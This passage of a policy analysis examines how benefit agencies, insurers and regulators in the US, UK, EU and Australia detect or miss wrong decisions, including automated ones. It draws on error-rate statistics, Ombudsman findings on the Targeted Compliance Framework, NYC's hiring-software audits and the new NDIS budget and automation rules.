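A household that a state wrongly turns away receives no payment, so the underpayment rate leaves it out. States sample these "negative" decisions separately and report a Case and Procedural Error Rate. As its name suggests, this rate covers faulty procedure as well as wrong results, so it does not equal the share of applicants whom a state should have accepted. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* lists goals of 1 percent for negative errors and 6 percent for payment errors.

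A new federal law will require states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027, according to USDA. These states must also submit a plan to address the root causes of their errors, which is close to what Mashaw wanted from quality control in the 1970s.

But a state's payment error rate does not rise when the state wrongly refuses someone. A state could try to reduce its bill by demanding more documents from every applicant, and people who struggle to gather them would be the most likely to lose out. It is too early to know whether states will do this, but evaluations of the new charges should also track the error rate for refusals. APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, points out that seven states with error rates above 13.33 percent get extra time before they have to pay. A state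 with a rate of 12 percent could therefore have to pay before one with a rate of 14 percent.

### What a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals found

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) avoided the limits of Medicare Advantage's appeal figures by sampling refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. It reported the results in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

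The investigators randomly selected 250 refusals of prior approval and 250 refusals to pay, all issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. After removing ineligible cases, they had 247 refusals of prior approval and 183 refusals to pay, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some.

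Of the refused requests for prior approval, 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules, so the government's traditional programme would probably have approved the care. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the projected total as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals in one week, or almost 85,000 a year at the same pace. Among refusals to pay, 18 percent were wrong. Ropes & Gray's *Medicare Advantage Regulatory Scrutiny Keeps Pace with Growth* (2022) lists human and software error among the main causes.

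With a simple random sample of 247, the true figure for refusals of prior approval could be between about 9 and 17 percent, far below the 80.7 percent of appealed refusals that insurers reversed in 2024.

| | Inspector general's sample | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2024 |
| Refusals covered | 247, chosen at random | The 11.5% that patients challenged |
| Who judged them | Coding experts and physicians | Usually the insurer |
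| Evidence | The existing files | Sometimes new documents as well |
| Share wrong or reversed | 13% | 80.7% |

Both percentages can be right. Suppose the 2019 error rate still held in 2024, so that 13,000 of every 100,000 refusals were wrong. Patients would appeal 11,500 of the 100,000, and insurers would reverse about 9,280. If every reversal corrected a wrong refusal, about 3,700 errors would remain. If half the reversals happened only because the patient's doctor sent a missing document, about 8,400 would remain. Even with a very high success rate on appeal, between a quarter and two-thirds of the errors could go uncorrected.

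The investigators could have narrowed this range by recording which of the sampled patients appealed and with what result. That would have tested almost directly how well complaints correct errors. But the sample contained only about 32 wrong refusals of prior approval, too few to compare patients with and without dementia.

Nor did the sample identify the other 1,600 or so wrong refusals from the same week.

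### Errors that the statistics leave out

Reviewers can count errors only after somebody has defined them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) samples five or six benefits each year and sorts what it finds into fraud, claimant error and official error. If a claimant gets less than she could because of her own mistake, such as failing to report a change of circumstances, DWP calls the shortfall "unfulfilled eligibility". It estimated these shortfalls at £3.7 billion for 2025–26, about three times the £1.2 billion that officials' mistakes cost claimants.

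In 2023–24 the department moved these shortfalls out of its fraud and error statistics and into a separate publication. The auditor had previously treated them as irregular spending. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2024-25* explains that he changed his view because the law requires claimants to give the department full and accurate information and keep it up to date, so a payment based on what the claimant has reported is lawful.

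This may be sound accounting, but it leaves out much of what matters to people who struggle to object. The woman with early dementia told her assessor that she still cooks. Under DWP's definition, the hours she lost would count as unfulfilled eligibility, and an official error statistic would exclude them.

The National Audit Office still disputes how DWP classifies some other overpayments. DWP sometimes blames a claimant for failing to declare income from another benefit, even though its own records show that she receives it. The National Audit Office considers this official error and puts the resulting overpayments at £62 million across the benefits DWP measured in 2025–26.

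Services Australia, which pays most of the country's benefits, reported that it paid people accurately 98.9 percent of the time, but the national auditor put the figure at 81.4 percent, according to YourLifeChoices' *Audit office calls out accuracy and timeliness of Centrelink payments*. The gap is so large that the two bodies probably counted different things. An agency that publishes an accuracy rate should also publish its definition of an error, including whose mistakes it counts.

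### A change in the law that the software missed

Australians who receive unemployment payments must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. The Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system, gives them demerits for failing to do so. Someone with enough demerits enters a "penalty zone", where a third failure can cancel the payment. Anyone whose payment is cancelled loses at least four weeks' income and has to apply again.

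Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" cut or cancel a recipient's payment if she had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate in her circumstances. For example, she might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But the software wasn't changed, and it still cancelled her payment as soon as an official recorded that she had no reasonable excuse, without anyone considering whether that was appropriate.

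The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The employment department's policy staff had assumed its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

Both responsible agencies had quality checks, but none caught the problem. The employment department tested whether the software followed its business rules, which it did. Services Australia had staff who checked whether legislation supported the agency's decisions, but they believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The same reviewers would have missed the error even in a random sample of a thousand files. Someone had to compare the software with the current wording of the law to find it.

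Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. Even after the pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a related provision. Parliament had also ordered the department to set up a framework to protect people who use its digital services, which it still had not done more than three years later.

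Once officials knew about the error, they could identify the people it had affected from their own records. Paying them was harder, because the department wanted to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the department had recommended $936,124.80 for 651 people, an average of about $1,438. The other 313 people could send more information to support their case, and 54 (17 percent) did.

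The Ombudsman called this approach unfair. It required people to find evidence that could be more than three years old, about an error they had not made. The department's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about $450,000. Some of them might have lost their payments lawfully anyway, but asking them all for evidence is hard to justify for a sum that small.

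The people affected were also badly placed to supply it. About 24 percent had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment, and 46 percent were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16 percent among users of the employment service. These figures describe the people who had reached the point of cancellation and don't show that the software treated anyone differently.

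Whether people entered the penalty zone may have depended partly on how well they could speak up for themselves. Before someone enters it, Services Australia interviews her to assess whether she can meet her requirements. In the interviews and later investigations that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the result depended most on how well the person could advocate for herself and how willing she was to tell a stranger about her life. Between July and September 2024, 61 percent of the decisions that someone could not meet her requirements rested on information she had only just disclosed. People who disclosed nothing may have had equally good reasons for not meeting theirs.

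### Reviews that mostly look for overpayments

Services Australia also pays the age pension to 2.67 million people. Officials estimate from a sample of recipients that it underpaid pensioners by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office. About 93 percent of the sampled records contained at least one discrepancy, usually because the pensioner had not reported something, but many discrepancies did not affect the payment.

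So the agency had a reasonable estimate of what it owed pensioners as a group. Its compliance programme, which reviews individual pensioners, was not designed to find the ones who were owed money. In those three years, staff completed 141,145 reviews, reduced the pension in 44 percent of them and raised 10,439 debts. When the agency reported on the reviews, it counted the reductions and debts but not the underpayments that reviewers found.

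Matching pension records with death records produced 96 percent of the money saved. No compliance activity covered the largest source of wrong payments, the value of people's investments. The auditor recommended that the programme also identify and report on underpaid pensioners, and Services Australia agreed.

Another of the agency's schemes suggests that it could find underpaid people fairly easily. Since 2023, staff have ended calls and visits by asking people who receive payments whether anything in their lives has changed. Of the conversations that led to an updated record, 21.3 percent raised the person's payment and 8.9 percent lowered it. These figures cover several kinds of benefit, but only people who had got through to the agency, and staff answered fewer than half of the calls to its phone line for older Australians. Services Australia could phone a random sample of pensioners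 to learn whether people who never call are more often underpaid.

The software that calculates the pension would be difficult to audit. It is more than 40 years old, and Services Australia has no document listing the rules the software applies. The agency has no process for calculating pensions independently, and it trains staff to trust the system's results. A reviewer could confirm that a payment matches the software's result but would have no way to tell whether that result was correct.

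### Searching records and sending letters

Two British efforts to correct state pensions show how much the outcome depends on whether the person affected has to reply. In the first, which began in January 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions searched its own records for married women, widows and people over 80 who might have been underpaid, in some cases since 1985. By March 2025 it had found 130,948 underpayments and repaid £804.7 million, or about £6,100 for each, according to ClearScore's *State Pension underpayments* (2026). MoneyAge's *134,000 pensioners underpaid over £1bn, report reveals* reports that the department's early estimates were similar for the number of pensioners but higher for the cost, at £1,034 million.

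The search did not depend on pensioners noticing an error, but outsiders prompted it. Steve Webb, a former minister who was by then a partner at the pension consultancy LCP, and the website This is Money brought a series of cases to DWP in early 2020, according to Financial Reporter's *134,000 people underpaid £1bn in state pensions, NAO investigation reveals*. The errors had already continued for decades. Unlike the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, these few complaints, which had strong backing, led to a correction for everyone.

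The other exercise concerned parents and carers, mostly mothers, whose records lacked a credit called Home Responsibilities Protection, which reduces the number of years of contributions needed for a full basic pension. From September 2023 the tax authority, HMRC, ran a publicity campaign and wrote to people who might be missing the credit, inviting them to claim it.

Few of them did. In March 2024, DWP had set aside £1.2 billion for the arrears it expected to pay. A year later it had reduced this to £29.8 million, mainly because it now expected far fewer people to apply. LCP stresses that the government had lowered its estimate of how many of the women it would be able to find, not its view of the size of the problem. Beyond the Vote, an unofficial site that follows parliamentary inquiries, gives a figure of 12,379 out of a potential 210,000 cases, about 6 percent.

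The two methods cannot be compared fairly. HMRC relied on letters partly because its records were worse. Parents who claimed Child Benefit before 2000 did not have to give a National Insurance number, so officials could not easily match the claim to a pension. Some people who received letters were also owed nothing. Still, the accounts show that when people did not reply, the amount the state expected to repay them fell by more than a billion pounds.

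An agency with incomplete records could still phone or visit the people most likely to be owed money, ask them the one or two questions its records can't answer, and fill in the claim for them. This would cost more per person than sending a letter, but might be worthwhile when arrears run to thousands of pounds.

Correcting past payments also leaves the cause of the errors in place. According to LCP, DWP was underpaying 6% of state pension claims in 2024–25, up from 5% the year before, even though the record search had just ended. Missing credits for parents were one of the main reasons.

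### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

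*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. The audits do not cover disability, so a video interview tool that gave low scores to everyone with a speech impairment could pass every year.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a count in which researchers found 14 audit reports among 267 employers, or about 5 percent. Some employers with no published audit may not use software that the law covers. The researchers also suspected that employers withheld unfavourable audits, since a lawyer might advise that breaking the law is less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination.

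New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited this approach in December 2025 and found it ineffective. When auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. The auditors knew which law they were asking about, so a rejected applicant who only suspects that software played a part would probably do worse.

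The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits itself and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Checking decisions without a complaint therefore achieves little if the people doing it don't know what to look for.

In its response, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and to review audits more carefully. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up ways of finding unreported violations, so it will continue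 to lack evidence of how widespread violations are.

The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own software. According to City & State (2026), it relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Cost, privacy and new debts

Reviewing cases takes staff, and agencies with backlogs are reluctant to spare them. When the Australian auditor asked why nearly all pension reductions came from death records, Services Australia replied that it was "unable to do reviews without data or staffing". Most agencies can spare enough staff to review a small random sample. Finding everyone affected by a faulty rule also takes little staff time if the agency can search for them by computer, as it could with the 964 cancelled payments. Errors in the facts about one person take more staff time to find, because somebody has to visit or phone. An agency could start with people who live alone and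 have a recorded cognitive disability, but it would also need to sample other people to estimate the error rate for everyone.

Searching records by computer raises privacy questions. Services Australia compares pension records with data from the tax office, prisons, border control and superannuation funds. Robodebt showed how much harm this can do when an agency misuses the data. After the Royal Commission, Services Australia suspended some of its data exchanges with the tax office in October 2023, including a yearly report on investment income. The suspension protected people from another faulty match, but it also left the agency without a check on income from bank accounts, which accounted for about $141 million in wrong pension payments in 2023–24.

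If outside data suggest that the agency owes someone money, it could pay her straight away and let her correct the record later. If the data suggest that she owes the agency money, an official should confirm this with her before anything changes. Under Robodebt, the Australian government often used averaged tax data to raise debts automatically and left people to disprove them.

The most serious objection to audits is that they can hurt the people they are meant to help. For every dollar Australian pensioners were underpaid, others were overpaid $2.76, so a thorough review of every pension would probably cut payments by more than it raised them. The economist Matt Grudnoff told The Point that an overpayment can be "as bad" as an underpayment if the person must repay it. A pensioner with dementia who forgot to declare an old savings account, for example, may have spent the extra money years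 ago.

Officials' mistakes also create such debts. In Britain, DWP has acknowledged that its guidance on carers' fluctuating earnings had been flawed since 2015. According to Beyond the Vote, about 26,000 of some 200,000 cases qualify to have a debt written off. A senior official told a House of Commons committee that the government had commissioned an independent review of these overpayments and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations.

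A new debt is also a new decision that someone may need to contest. The Australian auditor read 11 letters telling pensioners about a debt and found that six did not give enough information. A pensioner who never complained could therefore receive an unclear letter with a deadline and a demand for money because an auditor happened to select her file.

Agencies can reduce this risk by separating the search for errors from debt collection. They could promise that nobody in a random sample will have to repay money they received because of an honest mistake. This would cost little because a sample covers few people, and it might make people more willing to answer a reviewer's questions. In larger reviews, an agency could write off debts that its own staff or software caused. It could also send an independent advocate to anyone with a recorded disability before asking them to repay any other debt.

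## What current laws require, and of whom

New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software, but mostly waits for complaints before enforcing this. Similarly, laws elsewhere increasingly require organisations to assess a system before using it, but a person who wants someone to check a decision about her usually has to ask.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result, but the person has to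 find and use the process for doing so.

Article 22 does not apply if an official has a real say in the result, but an official's signature alone is not always enough to exempt a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 80 lets someone authorise a non-profit association to complain or sue on their behalf, which only helps people who already suspect that something is wrong. EU countries may also let associations act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, in a German consumer federation's case against Meta, the court confirmed that an association acting this way doesn't have to identify a particular victim first. The association can get an unlawful practice stopped, but it can't claim compensation for people who haven't authorised it.

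The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before an organization first uses an AI system. Article 27 requires public bodies and companies that provide public services to assess how most kinds of high-risk AI could affect people's rights. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits. The assessment must cover the groups the system is likely to affect, the harms they could suffer, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. An agency could use the assessment to plan for people who cannot complain, although Article 27 does not require an advocate for them.

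Article 77 lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights see the documents that organisations must keep under the Act. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the regulator to organise a test of the system. They can do both without a complainant. A test might reveal that a system gives people with dementia less than others with the same needs, but not that one woman's form wrongly records that she cooks.

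The Act's individual rights depend on someone making a complaint or a request. Article 85 lets anyone, including a neighbour or an association, complain to the regulator about a breach. Article 86 entitles a person affected by certain high-risk decisions to receive, on request, a clear explanation of the part AI played.

A fixed budget formula may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions.

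Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. It allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more cases than the GDPR does, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. An association needs a person's authorisation to bring a data protection complaint on their behalf, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate suspected discrimination without a named victim.

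In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Where appropriate, agencies must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not bind state agencies, such as Idaho's, or private insurers.

Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has barred the health insurers it covers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other qualified clinician must make that decision, taking account of the patient's own records. This applies to every such refusal, including those that nobody would have appealed. It works only if the clinician reads those records instead of approving whatever the software recommends.

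| Law or guidance | Duty before anyone objects | Who has the duty | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Have a lawful basis and safeguards for fully automated decisions | The organisation deciding | Human intervention if she asks; an association can act for her, in some countries without being asked |
| EU AI Act | Assess effects on rights before first use | Public bodies and some companies | An explanation if she asks; anyone may report a breach |
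| UK Act of 2025 | Tell people about significant automated decisions | The organisation deciding | Human intervention if she asks; an association can act with her authorisation |
| US memorandum of 2025 | Test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| California SB 1120 | Have a clinician decide on medical necessity | Health insurers | A clinician's decision without asking |
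| Australia's NDIS law | Take reasonable steps to keep automated actions lawful | The agency's chief executive | Review if she asks; she may bring a supporter to her assessment |

### How the NDIS will calculate a budget

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) serves many people who struggle to object to decisions. Parliament passed amendments to the scheme's law on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed them the next day, according to the NDIS. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force, but the new way of planning starts later. Adults will begin moving to it in April 2027, and the transition should finish by December 2030, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026).

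Under the new system, an assessor from the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) will hold a guided conversation with the participant, called a support needs assessment. It has four parts:

- **Core needs:** how often the person needs support, and how much, in 12 areas of life such as mobility and self-care.
- **Circumstances:** a questionnaire about matters such as where she lives and what help her relatives give.
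- **Targeted assessments:** up to 23 further sets of questions, on needs such as epilepsy care or home modifications, mostly using reports from health professionals.
- **Categories:** rules that translate the answers into the types of support she needs, out of 18.

According to the NDIA's *a new way of planning*, the core part adapts an older tool called I-CAN, short for Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. Care organisations have used I-CAN for more than 20 years.

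The "budget method", a set of legal rules, then converts the categories into funding amounts. A manual wheelchair may have a set market price, while a complex home modification needs a quote. For help at home, the method multiplies the estimated hours by the hourly cost. It also adjusts funding for people in remote places.

Suppose Daniel, whose assessor wrongly recorded that he takes the bus alone, gets 20 hours a week at $70 an hour, or $1,400. The right answer would have given him 24 hours, or $1,680. The mistake costs him $280 a week, or $14,560 a year. (These amounts are invented.) Plans will last up to five years, so he could lose $72,800 before the next scheduled assessment if nobody noticed.

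Some checks will happen without a complaint. The assessor will go over the answers with the participant at the end of the conversation. An official will check that the report is complete and meets the rules, and the participant will receive a copy in their preferred format. But only Daniel or someone who knows him can tell whether the report matches his life. If he nods when the assessor reads out the answer about the bus, that answer will probably pass every check.

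The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026) summarises 1,518 responses to an earlier consultation. Some respondents foresaw this problem, worrying that participants might be unable to explain how their disability affects them, might hide its effects, or might meet the assessor on a good day. They suggested spreading the assessment over several sessions and accepting diaries or videos as evidence.

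The core assessment will also record some of the skills that affect whether a person can contest a decision, including literacy and numeracy, understanding time, decision-making, seeking assistance, and advocacy. Before the agency sends a letter with a deadline, it will therefore know which participants are likely to have trouble with either. It could use those answers to have an independent advocate contact them automatically. Under the current plans, participants may bring a relative or an advocate to the assessment, but that is little help to people who have neither.

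### Whether the tribunal can change the total

A participant can take a disputed budget to internal review and then to the Administrative Review Tribunal. She can't appeal against the assessment alone, because the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing does not treat it as a separate decision, but reviewers can examine it when she challenges the plan. The tribunal can also arrange a replacement for all or part of the assessment.

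The tribunal can therefore change the total only through the formula. If a new assessment finds that Daniel needs 24 hours, or if an official applied the wrong hourly rate, his budget changes. If 20 hours is right, but the method allows $60 an hour and the only carers who can work with him charge $70, his $1,200 a week buys about 17 hours. The tribunal would have no error to correct, because the law allows the method to set an amount below a support's actual cost, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The method can also cap funding for a type of support, such as home modifications.

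Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) share the disability organisations' concern that the tribunal could no longer vary a plan directly. Their submission to a parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, comes from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The department says the tribunal will have all the original official's powers, but this does not remove the problem, because that official cannot choose a fairer total either.

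It is less clear whether the tribunal could correct a single wrong answer itself. According to the department's fact sheet, the remedy for inaccurate answers is a replacement assessment. Daniel would have to go through another conversation, in which he might agree with a wrong statement, and he could get a lower result. The rules could prevent this by letting the tribunal change the answer about the bus and recalculate. In August 2026 the government was still writing the rules and planned to release drafts later in the year.

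### The power to automate judgments

The new law also lets the NDIA's chief executive arrange for software to take official actions, including what the law calls "evaluative determinations". These involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment, or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the requirements.

The software may do this only by following a published decision tree. In an example from the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, always no if E, F, G or H is present, and any other case goes to a human. The chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to establish and that the answers match how she could decide herself. For example, software could approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's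 plan.

This is narrower than the phrase "automating discretion" suggests, but a program that can establish a fact may still fail to identify the reason for it. For example, software can easily detect that a participant's claim is late, but may not detect that it is late because she was in hospital. Where the law allows an excuse, the decision tree has to send late claims to a person, or she will get a refusal that a human might not have given her.

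The law currently lists only a few provisions for automation, mainly those on paying claims and on grouping the supports in existing plans. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, far too many to handle by hand. The minister can add other provisions through an instrument that parliament may disallow. Before adding one that involves judgment, the minister must be satisfied that automating it is appropriate. The government is considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency. It left the new planning process off the list because it had not yet settled how the process would work.

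Several safeguards apply to automated actions:

- Where the law already requires a notice, the notice must tell the person that a computer program took the action.
- The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what she could lawfully do herself.
- She can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and backdate the replacement to the day of the original action.
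- Existing rights to a review remain.

The first two duties are weaker than they look, because a decision stays valid even if the agency breaks them. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum suggests that a person who did not get the notice might still learn of the software's role from the agency's published documents. Few people with a rejected claim would think to look there, and those who can't read the rejection letter are even less likely to.

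The power to replace results is valuable because it does not require a formal appeal. The chief executive could use it to correct results for everyone affected by a faulty rule. But she cannot delegate it, so if software decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in 1,000 wrong, she would have 660 wrong results a day to consider. Brennan and colleagues also point out that she has no duty to consider a request, so the person affected approaches her "as a supplicant". They want ordinary staff to be able to correct mistakes, which seems right for errors in one person's file. The chief executive could keep responsibility for faults in the system.

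The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the chief executive found wrong and the kinds she replaced. It doesn't have to give an error rate, and errors she never heard about won't appear. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum says there will be testing, monitoring and audits. The minister can make specific steps compulsory, so the government could require random checks of automated decisions and publication of the results without passing another law.

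### A human signature on a computed budget

The budget calculation may not get most of these safeguards. The NDIA's *Update on the new way of planning for the NDIS* promises that trained staff, "not automated systems", will approve plans. But according to the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, planning is expected to involve at least computer-assisted decisions, and an agency generally needs no legal authorisation for software that only helps an official decide, for instance by making calculations or recommending a result.

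The new safeguards apply to actions that software takes under the legal authorisation. If software calculates Daniel's budget and an official approves it, the law apparently does not require the letter to mention the software. Legally, the official made the decision, so the chief executive could not use her new power to replace the result, and Daniel would have to ask for a review.

The official who signs must apply the budget method. She can question an incomplete report or arrange a new assessment, but she can't add four hours because the total looks too low. Her signature keeps the budget outside the rules on automation, but she doesn't have the freedom people expect a human decision-maker to have. Brennan and colleagues similarly argue that human involvement reduces automation only if the person has real power over the outcome. The EU court's ruling on credit scores rests on the same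 idea.

The Australian method will at least be public, because the government must set it out in legal rules. Participants in Idaho had to sue to find out how the state calculated their budgets. An organisation with expert help could examine the Australian formula and lobby to change it, though an individual appeal could not change it.

### The government's case and its critics

The government argues that the present system is inconsistent, slow and expensive. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that planners have no standard way to record what support someone needs, which leads to uneven decisions and more disputes at the tribunal. The NDIA expects the new assessment to reduce the need for expensive reports and give participants more time with staff. Participants keep the right to both stages of review.

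The first part of this case is strong for people who struggle to object, because an accurate standard assessment would help a woman who can't afford a therapist's report without her having to appeal. The claim about review rights is accurate about the route to review but omits how much less a reviewer can then do.

Accuracy is the weak point. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that nobody had tested the I-CAN tool on people with a variety of disabilities. The agency has since been running mock assessments and plans to use the results to refine the budget rules. If it published those results by type of disability and compared the budgets with independent judgments of need, outsiders could see whether the tool works less well for people who have difficulty describing their needs.

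Critics disagree about the remedy. In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked parliament to prohibit automated decision-making. Brennan and colleagues would generally keep software out of decisions that involve discretion or judgment, but would allow automation where it clearly benefits the person. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, wanted human oversight with the power to adjust a budget when evidence shows the assessment missed some of a person's needs.

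Amaze's proposal would do the most for Daniel. An official with the power to adjust budgets who learned about the bus could add the missing hours without making him start again. A ban on automated decisions could leave his budget as it is, since an official signs it, and would also stop software from quickly approving a cheap item he needs. The government could fairly object that a power to adjust budgets would bring back some of the inconsistency it wants to remove and favour people with better evidence. It could reduce that risk by making officials look for evidence themselves and publishing how often they adjust budgets for different groups.

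In May 2026, Brennan and colleagues feared that the bill as introduced could deprive participants of internal review, because the law treats the computer's decision as the chief executive's and the NDIS Act stops officials from reviewing their own decisions. According to Parliament of Australia's memorandum, the chief executive may review these decisions despite that rule. A July amendment also requires the agency to publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). A week gives a disability organisation little time to find an expert and respond.

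The main disputed powers stayed in the revised bill, and the final round of Senate amendments seems to have left them unchanged. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no amendments about automation.

Independent reviewers must examine how the law has affected access, participants' results, and review and appeal rights, but official documents give different dates for this. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum ties the work to a review that must begin in October 2027, while the July fact sheet gives 2029. In October 2027, the first adults would have been under the new system for about six months, and few of their disputes would have reached the tribunal.

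### When a participant does not respond

Other parts of the same law let the agency suspend the plan of a participant who does not respond to requests for information. If she remains out of contact for 90 days after that, she can lose her place in the scheme.

The July amendments require the agency to do much more to reach her before suspension. It must make at least five attempts by her preferred means of contact, with three to four months between the first and the last. Attempts made while she is homeless, in hospital or in an institution do not count. These protections are useful for people in crisis and apply automatically, but they may still fail a woman with severe depression who is at home and not answering her phone. A visit before suspension would be more likely to reach her.

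Under a change made by the Senate, the law treats a request for a plan reassessment as refused if the agency has not decided on it within 90 days, and the participant can then ask for a review. This stops the agency from blocking a review by doing nothing. But the participant still has to keep track of the deadline, know that no answer counts as a refusal, and ask for the review. The law could instead require the agency to send overdue requests to a reviewer automatically.

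People who need 24-hour care also have to act if a general funding cut threatens that care. They have 90 days from when the cut applies to them to request a variation of their plan. The agency has promised to give people with high support needs more information before the changes start. It holds their plans, so it could check for itself whether each of them still has enough money for 24-hour care.

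The law protects participants better when the agency says they owe a debt. The agency must tell a participant that she has a debt and why, give her 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover it. It may also waive debts of less than $500 that would cost too much to collect. A duty to explain would have helped Robodebt's victims, but a person who cannot respond within 28 days may still repay money she doesn't owe.

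### The aged-care tool

In Australia's aged-care system, staff have to accept the results that the Integrated Assessment Tool computes. By March 2026, people had made 834 requests for a review of those results, and demand for advocacy had risen by 50 percent since the tool's introduction, according to Brennan and colleagues. The review requests later reached 989.

News coverage may have prompted some people to seek help, and people with dementia who live alone are probably under-represented in both counts. But the rise in demand gave advocates much more work, so anyone who phoned late may have waited longer.

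EconoTimes reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the department had run the system unreasonably, and that the Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace clinically inappropriate results. The NDIS law contains a similar power, but only one person may use it, and it apparently does not apply to budgets that an official has signed.
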